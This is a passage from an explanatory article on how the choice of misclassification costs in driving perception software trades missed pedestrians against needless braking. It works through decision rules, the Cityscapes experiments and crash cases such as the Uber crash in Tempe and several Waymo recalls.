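# Symmetric and asymmetric misclassification costs in object detection for driving

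## How a driving system turns camera data into labels, and what a cost of error is

A misclassification cost is a number for how bad it is to mistake one class of thing for another. In automated driving, the classes include road surface, pedestrians, parked cars and traffic signs. Perception software uses sensor data to estimate the probability of each class and then picks one, sometimes wrongly. If it labels a pedestrian as empty road, the car may run the person over, whereas if it labels empty road as a pedestrian, the car brakes hard for no reason. Symmetric costs assign the same number to both mistakes, while asymmetric costs allow different numbers, normally a much larger one for the missed pedestrian. The usual way of choosing a label implies symmetric costs, even if the engineers never discussed them.

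### From the camera frame to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules running from the sensors to the actuators. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw measurements. The perception module finds and classifies objects and identifies the drivable area. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planning module computes the car's path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

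A camera frame enters the system as a grid of coloured pixels. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) gives the grid size as 2048 by 1024 in Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). For each pixel or candidate object, a neural network outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.51 for road and 0.49 for human. These probabilities sum to 1, but they are estimates and may not match how often each class actually occurs.

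A separate step, the decision rule, then turns the list of probabilities into a single class label. In most software it is one line of code. MathWorks, for example, documents a function that takes a network's scores and returns the class with the highest score. In a Cityscapes frame, such a rule runs about 2.1 million times, once per pixel. The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames a second, so a car that labelled every pixel at that rate would make about 36 million such choices each second.

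After labelling objects, a driving system tracks them. For example, the *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, which is open-source driving software, describes a tracker that matches objects from frame to frame, gives each one an identity, estimates its velocity and publishes the result ten times a second. A prediction step then works out each object's likely paths along the lanes of a stored map and passes them to the planning component.

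The label can affect all of these later steps, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labeled her a vehicle. Over the following seconds, the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. The software predicted movement differently for each label. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that she was crossing. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her observed speed that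 she would cross.

The software did not place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber told investigators it had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to step in, was looking down; her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The software had detected the woman all along but misclassified her, and the one-second delay was meant to prevent the opposite error, braking for a hazard that did not exist. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes.

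A wrong label does not always affect braking. Autoware also sends the planner lidar points from obstacles that rise from the ground, so the planner can still avoid an object that no detector has classified. Many cars combine several kinds of sensor for the same reason.

Some current systems do not have the chain just described. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced its whole stack, from camera input to actuation, with a single neural network. Such "end-to-end" systems vary a good deal in how much of the old structure they keep. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes systems such as UniAD, which keep perception, prediction and planning as separate parts but train them towards a shared objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that "end-to-end" does not generally mean that a system lacks structure. However,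 *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists a family of systems with no explicit perception task. If a system never produces labels, misclassification costs cannot be applied to them, and any judgement about which errors are worse has to enter through the training objective.

### Detectors, segmentation and the "background" class

Perception software labels a scene in two main ways. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of the image a class. An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score, and leaves the rest of the image unlabeled.

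Segmentation and detection therefore miss a pedestrian in different ways. Segmentation must give every pixel a class, so it labels hers as road, pavement or wall. A detector leaves her off its list of objects, which is also a misclassification because it assigns her to "background", the class for everything it does not report. Usually a threshold on the confidence score determines this assignment. In Autoware, the standard lidar detector, CenterPoint, uses a threshold of 0.35, while the camera detector BEVDet keeps objects with a score of at least 0.2. BEVDet would therefore keep a pedestrian with a score of 0.3, and CenterPoint would discard her. Whoever sets such a threshold is trading missed objects against false detections, even if the configuration file lists it as an ordinary parameter.

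Most experiments with costs drawn from public surveys use segmentation, which is why many of the figures in this field are based on pixel counts. The same reasoning applies to detectors once background is one of the classes.

### Counting the errors

A confusion occurs when the software predicts one class for something that belongs to another. For a given class, the confusion is either a miss (the software fails to report an object that is there) or a false alarm (the software reports an object that is not there). If the software labels a human pixel as road, for example, that pixel is a miss for the human class and a false alarm for the road class.

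Three ratios summarise the counts for a class. Precision is the share of reported pixels or objects that are real. Recall is the share of real ones that the software reports. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between prediction and truth divided by the total area they cover, which equals correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. Mean IoU is the average IoU over all classes. The table applies these ratios to an invented image with 1,000 human pixels, which the same network labels under a strict and a lenient setting.

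| Setting | Correct human pixels | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 50 | 200 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Lenient | 950 | 300 | 50 | 76% | 95% | 73% |

The lenient setting misses a quarter as many human pixels as the strict one but has a lower IoU, because IoU weights misses and false alarms equally. A team that tunes its software for the best IoU would choose the strict setting here and miss 150 more human pixels.

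A network can also score well on pixel counts while overlooking distant people, because someone near the car fills far more of the image than someone at the end of the street. To correct for this, Cordts and colleagues added a second version of IoU for road users, which gives more weight to each pixel of a small object and less to each pixel of a large one. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) also counts whole segments, and treats a person as overlooked only if the prediction does not overlap that person at all. This test is lenient, since a person counts as detected even if only one shoe is labelled correctly.

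### The cost matrix and the cost-based rule

Precision and recall describe errors after the fact. A cost matrix puts a price on each confusion beforehand. It is a table of values c(predicted, actual), with one row for every class the software can predict and one column for every class that can really be there. Correct labels cost nothing, so the diagonal contains zeros. With two classes, and a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, it looks like this:

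| | Actual: road | Actual: human |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted: road** | 0 | 10 |
| **Predicted: human** | 1 | 0 |

Rows are predicted classes and columns are true classes, so the 10 is c(road, human), the cost of predicting road where a human stands. Swapping rows and columns would assign a cost of 10 to a needless stop and 1 to a missed person. Larger values in the human column, which holds the costs of missing humans, push recall up, while larger values in the human row, which holds the costs of false alarms for humans, protect precision.

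The cost-based rule uses this table to choose the label. For each candidate label k, it multiplies the cost of predicting k by the probability of each possible true class y and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected cost}(k) = \sum_{y} c(k, y)\, p(y)$$

It then chooses the label with the lowest sum. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) motivates this rule with an object to which the network assigns a 51% probability of being road and a 49% probability of being human. The sums below are for this example, first with a cost of 1 for either error and then with the costs in the matrix above.

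| Costs | Expected cost of "road" | Expected cost of "human" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 × 0.51 + 1 × 0.49 = 0.49 | 1 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.49 = 0.51 | Road |
| Miss ten times as costly | 0 × 0.51 + 10 × 0.49 = 4.90 | 1 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.49 = 0.51 | Human |

The network and its probabilities are the same in both rows. With equal costs, the rule picks the more probable class, so the car drives on towards something that is almost as likely to be a person as not. With the ten-to-one matrix, the rule picks "human", and would do so until the probability of a human fell below one in eleven, or about 9%. Much smaller ratios can also change a label. In another example from Chan and colleagues' 2022 paper, the network assigns 60% to "street" and 40% to "dog", and missing a dog costs twice as much as falsely detecting one. The expected cost is 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the rule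 picks "dog".

The labels depend only on the ratios between the costs. Multiplying every entry in the matrix by a thousand would change no label, so the costs need no unit such as euros or injuries. The ten in the example is arbitrary, and a defensible figure would have to be based on the harm each error causes.

Extra caution about humans leads to more false alarms. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and the software encounters many spots with a 10% chance of a human. Under the ten-to-one matrix, it labels all of them human and is wrong nine times out of ten. Chan and colleagues write that if the cost of a miss keeps rising, the software eventually finds every human but also labels many other things human, and the car brakes so often that it is of little practical use.

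The word "symmetric" has two meanings in these papers. In mathematics, a matrix is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, so c(road, human) equals c(human, road). Such a matrix can still have grades of severity, say 10 for confusing road and human in either direction and 1 for confusing car and bus. Chan and colleagues use the word in this sense in 2022, when they ask whether overlooking a human in favour of the street is as severe as the reverse. The "simple symmetric cost function" in the 2019 paper is stricter because it gives every confusion the same cost. From here on, "symmetric costs" has only this stricter meaning, and "asymmetric costs" are costs that differ with the confusion and with its direction.

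### Cityscapes and its six groups

Both papers by Chan and colleagues test their costs on the Cityscapes dataset, so what it contains limits what their results can show. Cordts and colleagues recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, during spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Human annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and labelled another 20,000 images more coarsely. The labels cover 30 classes, but the benchmark uses only 19 because the others are too rare.

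Even the "actual" class in such data is a human judgement. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images in fine detail, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. Some of the confusion measured in a test is therefore disagreement about where an object ends or what it is.

A cost matrix for 19 classes has 342 off-diagonal entries, too many to set carefully. Chan and colleagues therefore merge the classes into six groups (driveable, non-driveable, static, info, human and dynamic), which leaves 30 costs to set between groups. In the 2019 experiments, confusing classes from different groups has the cost set for that pair of groups, while confusing classes within a group, such as mistaking a car for a bus, has a cost of only 0.1. Sky belongs to none of the six groups because failing to detect it poses no danger, and the 2019 paper sets the cost of predicting it at 1,000 so that the software never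 does. Chan and colleagues call this grouping a first attempt and think a finer one would probably be more appropriate.

In the 2022 matrices, driveable is the first group and human is the fifth, so the entry in the first row and fifth column is the cost of predicting driveable ground where there is a human.

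## What equal costs assume about errors

Software that picks the most probable class has no explicit cost matrix, but Chan and colleagues explain in *The Ethical Dilemma* (2019) why this is equivalent to giving every misclassification the same cost.

### From a constant cost to the most probable class

Call the constant cost λ. Every wrong label costs λ and every correct label costs nothing, so the expected cost of predicting class k is

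$$\text{expected cost}(k) = \sum_{y \neq k} \lambda\, p(y) = \lambda\,(1 - p(k))$$

The term for y = k disappears because a correct label has zero cost. Since all the probabilities sum to 1, those of the other classes sum to 1 − p(k). That sum is smallest for the class with the largest p(k), so under constant costs the cost-based rule always picks the most probable class. This highest-probability rule is also called the maximum a-posteriori (MAP) rule or the Bayes decision rule, and Chan and colleagues call its cost matrix "robotistic".

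If a hypothetical pixel has probabilities of 0.40 for road, 0.35 for human and 0.25 for pavement, and every error costs λ, the expected costs of these labels are 0.60λ, 0.65λ and 0.75λ. "Road" has the lowest expected cost, so it is the chosen label even though the pixel is probably not road.

The value of λ doesn't affect which label has the lowest expected cost, because it multiplies every expected cost by the same factor. A team that considers every error catastrophic therefore gets the same labels as one that considers every error trivial.

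Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, make this point for two classes in a study of fairness in automated decisions. With two classes, the cost-based rule reduces to a threshold on the probability of the class of interest, here "human":

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

Equal costs give a threshold of one half, and the ten-to-one matrix gives one eleventh. The formula can also be used to calculate the cost ratio from a threshold. If Autoware's confidence scores were accurate probabilities, its thresholds of 0.35 for CenterPoint and 0.2 for BEVDet would imply that a miss costs about 1.9 and 4 times as much as a false alarm, respectively.

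### What a constant cost ignores

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) note in *MetaFusion* that no rule has a lower expected number of wrong pixels than the highest-probability rule, provided that the probabilities are accurate. Using this rule therefore means aiming for the fewest errors, which makes sense only if all errors are equally bad.

Equal costs assume that neither the direction of an error nor the classes involved matter, so confusing a person with the street is no worse than confusing a building with a tree. *Not all Mistakes are Equal* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a car under automated control hit a lorry and the car's driver died. According to the paper, the manufacturer attributed the crash to a vision system that had classified the white lorry as bright sky. Under equal costs, that error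 counts the same as labelling a patch of cloud as a lorry.

A constant cost also ignores the situation and what the car does next. An error counts the same whether the object is five metres ahead or at the far end of the street, and whether the car is moving at walking pace or motorway speed. Mistaking a car for a bus may not change the planned path, but mistaking a wall for road could send the car into the wall. Sensoy and colleagues write that the cost of a wrong classification comes from the action it leads to, and that this cost can differ between agents and contexts.

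An unequal cost matrix removes only some of these assumptions. Its entries c(predicted, actual) can differ by class and by direction of error, but they don't depend on speed, distance or the planner's response. The matrix therefore assigns the same cost to missing a pedestrian on the pavement as to missing one stepping off the kerb.

In segmentation, using equal costs per pixel also means assuming that an error's severity is proportional to the number of pixels mislabelled. A mislabelled strip of building façade can contain more pixels than a whole pedestrian in the distance, and it then counts as a worse error than missing the pedestrian.

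### Where the assumption enters

In a perception system, the assumption of equal costs applies both when the software picks a label and when the team scores the result. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, counts all errors equally. *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, 2022) points out that this favours frequent classes. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that people make up 0.22% of the training pixels in a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 European street scenes. A network that never predicted a person could still label up to 99.8% of those pixels correctly.

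It is tempting to blame the training as well, but the usual training loss, cross-entropy, sets no cost for any confusion. For each pixel, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Suppose that a certain kind of blurred shape turns out to be a human 30% of the time and road the rest of the time. If the network gives these shapes a human probability of q, its average loss is

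$$-0.3\,\ln q - 0.7\,\ln(1-q)$$

The expected cross-entropy is about 0.76 for q = 0.1, 0.61 for q = 0.3 and 0.69 for q = 0.5. It is lowest when q equals the true frequency, 0.3. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the network towards accurate probabilities, which an engineer can then combine with any cost matrix, equal or unequal.

Sensoy and colleagues are more critical of cross-entropy, objecting that it uses only the probability of the correct class and ignores how the network spreads the rest over the wrong ones. For a single pixel they are right. If a human pixel gets 0.5 for "human", the loss is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to "road" or to "rider", although mistaking a human for road would be more dangerous. But over a whole dataset, a network that keeps giving "road" too much probability has a higher loss on the pixels that are actually riders. Cross-entropy does not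 account for harm, but that does not mean it treats all errors as equally harmful, because the misclassification costs can still be set after training.

This defence of cross-entropy assumes a network that can match the true frequency for every kind of shape. Real networks have limited capacity and data, so they fit some classes better than others. *Loss Max-Pooling for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) notes that the traditional segmentation loss gives every pixel equal weight. A small improvement on road pixels can therefore outweigh a large one on a rare class. In extreme cases, the network does not learn the rare class at all. *Dense FixMatch* (2022) reports that one of its set-ups, trained with only 92 labelled images from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, never learned the least frequent class, birds.

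Some of the preference for frequent classes is justified. If pedestrians are rare, an ambiguous blur is probably not a pedestrian, and an accurate probability should reflect this. The preference becomes a problem when the frequencies on the road differ from those in training. In the Volkswagen data, for instance, no pedestrians appear in the upper part of the training images, so the network learns to give them a low probability there. This is wrong where the street climbs ahead of the car and pedestrians appear higher in the image.

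Chan and colleagues' *MetaFusion* paper isolates this effect in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers trained ten networks, each with 90% of a different class removed from the training data, and tested them on 1,000 pictures of every class. With the highest-probability rule, the networks missed on average 611 of the 1,000 pictures in the depleted class and raised 39 false alarms for it. When the researchers divided each class's probability by that class's share of the training data, the misses fell to 271 and the false alarms rose to 432. Overall accuracy, which the highest-probability rule is meant to maximize, also rose, from 75.5% to 76.6%, because the depleted class was rare in training but as common as the others in the test.

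### The maximum-likelihood rule: rare classes cost more

Dividing by class frequency is the maximum-likelihood rule, and it also corresponds to a cost matrix. Write f(y) for the share of training pixels that belong to class y. The cost of missing class y is then λ/f(y), whichever wrong label the software chooses, and the expected cost of predicting k becomes

$$\text{expected cost}(k) = \lambda \left( \sum_{y} \frac{p(y)}{f(y)} - \frac{p(k)}{f(k)} \right)$$

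The sum runs over all classes and has the same value for every candidate label, so the label with the lowest expected cost is the one with the largest p(k)/f(k). By Bayes' theorem, this is the class that makes the observed image data most likely, hence the name. The network's probability depends on both what the pixel looks like and how often the class occurs, and dividing by f(k) removes the effect of class frequency.

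The divisor must be the frequency of the actual class. One equation in Chan and colleagues' paper on class imbalance divides by the frequency of the predicted class instead. That would assign high costs to predicting rare classes, which is the opposite of the rule's purpose. *The Ethical Dilemma* gives the correct form, and the experiments in both papers on the maximum-likelihood rule divide the probabilities correctly.

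For two classes, the cost ratio equals the ratio of their pixel counts. Cityscapes has roughly 25 times as many road pixels as person pixels, according to *MetaFusion*, so under the rule, labeling a person as road costs about 25 times as much as labeling road as a person. *Decomposition Sampling for Efficient Region Annotations in Active Learning* (2025) reports that the rarest Cityscapes class, motorcycle, has 0.27% as many pixels as road, which gives a ratio of about 370. In the Volkswagen data, 1.5 billion pixels show driveable ground and 13 million show people. The last column of the table gives the probability above which the rare class is chosen when only the two classes are possible.

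| Dataset | Frequent class | Rare class | Cost ratio | Rare class wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Road | Person | 25 | 3.8% |
| Cityscapes | Road | Motorcycle | 370 | 0.27% |
| Volkswagen | Driveable | Person | 115 | 0.86% |

These ratios are poor estimates of harm. They imply that missing a motorcycle is about fifteen times as bad as missing a person. They also imply that missing a person is over four times as bad in the Volkswagen data as in Cityscapes, probably because Volkswagen's cameras also recorded motorways and country roads, where few people walk. In Cityscapes, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, and Chan and colleagues saw that frequency-based costs could favour static objects over people. For *MetaFusion* they therefore merged the 19 classes into eight broader categories, which made humans clearly rarer than every other category. Whether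 the weights look sensible thus depends on how the classes are grouped.

The highest-probability rule minimises the share of all pixels that are wrong, so it gives each pixel the same weight, while the maximum-likelihood rule minimises the average miss rate across classes, so it gives each class the same weight, whether it is "person" or "fence". *DSNet for Real-Time Driving Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2018) similarly observes that weighting training losses by class frequency eases the imbalance but leaves all classes equally important. The network's designers were therefore interested in adding a separate, human-assigned weight for importance to driving.

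### What happens to rare objects

Chan and colleagues first tried the maximum-likelihood rule on street scenes with the Volkswagen data. They computed the class frequencies separately for each position in the image and smoothed them, without changing the trained network. On 200 test images, the maximum-likelihood rule agreed with the highest-probability rule on most pixels. The two differed mainly along object edges, where the highest-probability rule favored the more frequent class and the maximum-likelihood rule favored the rarer one.

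Switching from the highest-probability rule to the maximum-likelihood rule reduced the share of person segments (connected patches of person pixels) that the software missed entirely from 36% to 17%. Average recall per segment rose from 48.1% to 73.1%, but precision fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. The images contained 368 person segments, while the highest-probability rule reported 289 and the maximum-likelihood rule reported 857. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

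*MetaFusion* repeated the comparison on the 500 public validation images of Cityscapes with a light network (MobileNetV2) and a stronger one (Xception65). Misses and false alarms in the table are counts of human segments.

| Network | Rule | Misses | False alarms | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Highest-probability | 839 | 865 | 68.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | Maximum-likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 60.0% |
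| Xception65 | Highest-probability | 679 | 774 | 75.3% |
| Xception65 | Maximum-likelihood | 421 | 3,003 | 70.5% |

Each avoided miss came with about eleven extra false alarms for the light network and about nine for the stronger one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which pixel frequencies don't measure. A team that ranked its systems by mean IoU would reject the change in both cases.

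Chan and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the rule by blending the class frequencies with equal weights. When they went 90% of the way to the full rule, the light network's misses fell to 631 and its false alarms rose to 1,644, which is fewer than four extra false alarms per avoided miss. The final step, from 99.5% to the full rule, avoided nine more misses and added 1,730 false alarms, or about 190 per avoided miss. Most of the reduction in misses came early, and setting costs strictly by frequency went far past the point where avoiding a miss added only a few false alarms.

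### Is the default neutral?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the highest-probability rule. It makes the fewest errors when the probabilities are accurate, and with a good network it identifies people fairly well. In *The Ethical Dilemma*, Chan and colleagues ran a strong network on Cityscapes and looked at the part of the image that usually shows the road. The rule found 95% of the person pixels there, with a precision of 90%. The people it got wrong were mostly standing behind cars or around corners. On this view, engineers should focus on improving networks, so that fewer pixels are doubtful enough for the cost matrix to affect their classification.

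With the default, engineers also don't have to defend a specific ratio between a missed pedestrian and a needless stop. If they chose 10, they would have to explain why not 50, and some schools of ethics reject weighing lives at all. Engineers can also argue that perception should report what is there and leave the assessment of harm to the planner, which has information about the car's speed and options.

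That last argument supports postponing the choice of label, rather than making it early with equal costs. A planner that receives only the label "road" has no access to the 49% probability that the network gave "human". It can weigh the harm only if perception passes on the probabilities, and then perception doesn't have to choose a label, with equal costs or any others.

Chan and colleagues reply mainly that the engineer has already set the costs. A network produces probabilities, so some rule has to turn them into labels, and different rules lead to different numbers of overlooked people and needless stops. They argue that choosing a rule means, in the long run, choosing how to weigh human lives against other considerations, so the choice is not purely technical even when the rule is mathematically simple. The same applies, they argue, to the maximum-likelihood rule, because its costs also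 come from a formula that contains no estimate of harm. In their view, better networks do not remove the problem, because every network that outputs probabilities needs a rule.

The reply shows that the default has costs built into it, but not that those costs are wrong, and Chan and colleagues say they do not defend an alternative. Someone could knowingly accept equal costs, but they would then have to accept that overlooking a person on the street is no worse than an unjustified emergency stop, which Chan and colleagues think contradicts common sense. Not knowing the right ratio is a weak reason for choosing 1, because people who disagree over whether a missed pedestrian is 5 or 500 times as bad as a needless stop still agree that it is worse.

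## Deriving unequal costs from the harm each error does

Because the harm of a wrong label comes from the action it leads to, an engineer can derive costs from the car's behaviour, in four steps:

1. Group the classes that the car treats in the same way.
2. Write down the action that each label triggers.
3. Estimate the harm of each action for every class that could really be there.
4. Divide the harms by one of them, usually the harm of a needless stop, so that only ratios remain.

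### Grouping classes by how the car must treat them

Traffic law is a good starting point for the grouping because it already prescribes different behaviour towards different objects. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) went through the German road traffic regulations and listed what a car must do about each kind of object, such as letting pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. They then merged objects towards which the car has the same duties. A tree and a wall can share a category although they look different. Road users and wild animals stay separate because a car may have to yield to a road user but not to a deer.

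German road regulations don't rank collisions, so Mori and colleagues split some categories further according to what a crash would do. They separated pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from people in cars, who have a crumple zone around them. They divided obstacles by whether hitting one would probably injure someone, which they judged from its rigidity and size. They also considered erratic movement, which drivers expect from children and animals. This gave them 49 categories, compared with 23 in nuScenes, the driving dataset with the most object-detection classes in their review.

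A full cost matrix for 49 classes has 2,352 off-diagonal entries. The engineer can estimate far fewer values by starting from the car's actions, because a predicted label matters only through the action it triggers. If the car has five possible actions, the engineer needs at most 5 × 49 = 245 harm estimates, one for each combination of action and true class.

Mori and colleagues also used German penalties to judge severity. Penalties typically rise from a simple infraction, through hindering others, to damaging property, and negligently injuring someone is a criminal offence. This gives an order of severity, but the cost-based rule requires ratios, and a criminal conviction is not a fixed multiple of a fine. Mori and colleagues found that most confusions between their legal categories lead directly to breaking a rule, and they count all of these as critical. Giving every critical confusion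 the same cost would therefore make the costs nearly equal again. They also note that the direction of an error matters, since mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. Their categories come from reasoning about one country's law, and they say that nobody has yet validated them for driving.

### Estimating the harm of each action

The table below applies the middle two steps to three classes. The harms are invented, with needless braking for a "pole" set to 1.

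| Label | What the car does | Harm if road | Harm if pole | Harm if human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Drives on | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Pole | Brakes and keeps clear of a fixed object | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Human | Brakes early and waits for movement | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Driving into a pole damages the car and may hurt its passengers, and driving into a person is far worse. If the car classifies a person as a pole, it brakes but may pass too close because it treats the person as a stationary object, so this error has a cost of 5. Classifying road as a person has a higher cost than classifying it as a pole because the car stops earlier and waits longer. Classifying a pole as a person has a cost of only 1 because the car had to slow down for the pole anyway.

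Correct labels have a cost of 0 in this table, although braking for a real person also jolts the passengers and delays traffic, because the costs measure only the extra harm compared with the correct label. Suppose braking does 1 unit of unavoidable harm and hitting the person does 101. Subtracting 1 from every entry in the human column gives 0 for the correct label and 100 for "road". This lowers the expected cost of every label by the probability of a human, so it doesn't change which label has the lowest expected cost.

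Each entry is an average over many possible outcomes. A needless stop usually does no damage but occasionally causes a crash. Its average harm is the chance of a crash times the crash's severity, plus the discomfort and delay that occur every time.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The two-class threshold from earlier takes a simpler form with the cost ratio r, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If p is the probability of a human, predicting "road" has an expected cost of r × p and predicting "human" has one of 1 − p, so "human" is the cheaper label when

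$$1 - p < r\,p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

| Cost ratio r | Report a human above | False alarms per real person at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

As the last column shows, among objects whose probability of being human is right at the threshold, there are r false alarms for every real person. Choosing the ratio r therefore means deciding how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid missing one person.

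For large ratios, doubling the ratio roughly halves the threshold. A team that can only narrow the ratio to between 50 and 200 gets a threshold between 0.5% and 2%. Objects whose probability of being human falls outside that range get the same label at either threshold, so the team can count how many objects in its recordings fall inside the range before it debates the exact ratio.

Very high ratios also require the network to estimate very small probabilities accurately. With a ratio of 1,000, an object with a 0.05% chance of being a person is classified as road, and one with a 0.2% chance is classified as a person. Checking a predicted probability of 0.1% takes many thousands of cases, since only about one in a thousand should turn out to be a person.

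### Three classes: when "pole" is the best label

With three or more classes, the best label may be neither the most probable class nor the one that is most costly to miss. Suppose the network gives an object a 60% probability of being road, 30% of being a pole and 10% of being human. With the harms from the table above, the expected costs are:

| Label | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13 |
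| Pole | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 |
| Human | 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5 |

The cost-based rule selects "pole" instead of "road", which the highest-probability rule would select. Braking for a pole would also avoid hitting a person if the object is one, and it costs less than stopping for a human if the object turns out to be road.

Raising the cost of taking a person for road from 100 to 1,000 would not change this label. It would raise the expected cost of "road" from 13 to 103, but "road" was already rejected at 13. The choice between "pole" and "human" depends on the cost of taking a person for a pole. If that cost is 5, "human" has the lower expected cost when 5 × p(human) is greater than p(road) + p(pole), which equals 1 − p(human). This is the two-class threshold with r = 5, so "human" needs a probability above one in six. If the cost were 20, the threshold would be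 one in 21, and the object in the example would be labeled "human". A team could therefore set the cost of taking a person for road carefully and still leave the cost that decides this label at an unexamined initial value.

### When the car does not brake for the wrong label

Mistaking a person for a pole does little harm in this example only because the car brakes for poles. The Uber car in Tempe did not brake for most of the labels it gave the woman. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and until just before impact, the paths it predicted for her under the wrong labels did not cross the car's path. It also ignored "other" objects unless they were directly in the car's path. 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was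 walking towards.

For most of the approach, mistaking this pedestrian for a vehicle was therefore about as dangerous as mistaking her for empty road. An engineer who based costs on how similar the classes are, reasoning that someone pushing a bicycle is almost a cyclist, would have set them far too low. A cost matrix also has no entry for a label that keeps changing, as this pedestrian's did.

Uber had also designed the braking system to limit the harm of false alarms. After waiting one second, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. It capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and limited its increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the first second of braking took only about 6 mph off the car's speed.

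These settings relied on the human operator, whom Uber expected to take over in an emergency. If the operator is attentive, delayed braking does little harm and unnecessary hard braking is the greater worry, but the same delay can be fatal if the operator is looking at a phone. A harm estimate therefore has to account for who else could still prevent the crash, and how reliably.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. It also let deceleration build up four times as fast, which cuts the car's speed by about 13 mph in the first second if the cap is still 7 m/s². Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software. It reported that the software classified the woman as a pedestrian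 from about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Braking that early is not an emergency manoeuvre, so most of the improvement probably came from better classification and tracking rather than the new emergency settings.

A car can also detect an obstacle and misjudge the harm of hitting it. In May 2024, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed in an alley. There were no passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 cars and reported the defect to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

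- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system had "assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo's filing does not define the damage score or explain why it was low. The name suggests an estimate of how bad a collision with that object would be, which is the kind of number needed in the third step of the procedure. Nothing in the filing suggests that the software misclassified the pole. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to the map, so it didn't rely on a better score alone.

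Two more recent Waymo recalls also concern what the car did, and a cost matrix would miss at least one of them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through. A cost matrix would miss this failure because it assigns zero cost to a correct label. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because it failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the second would show up as a misclassification.

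### The harm of braking for nothing

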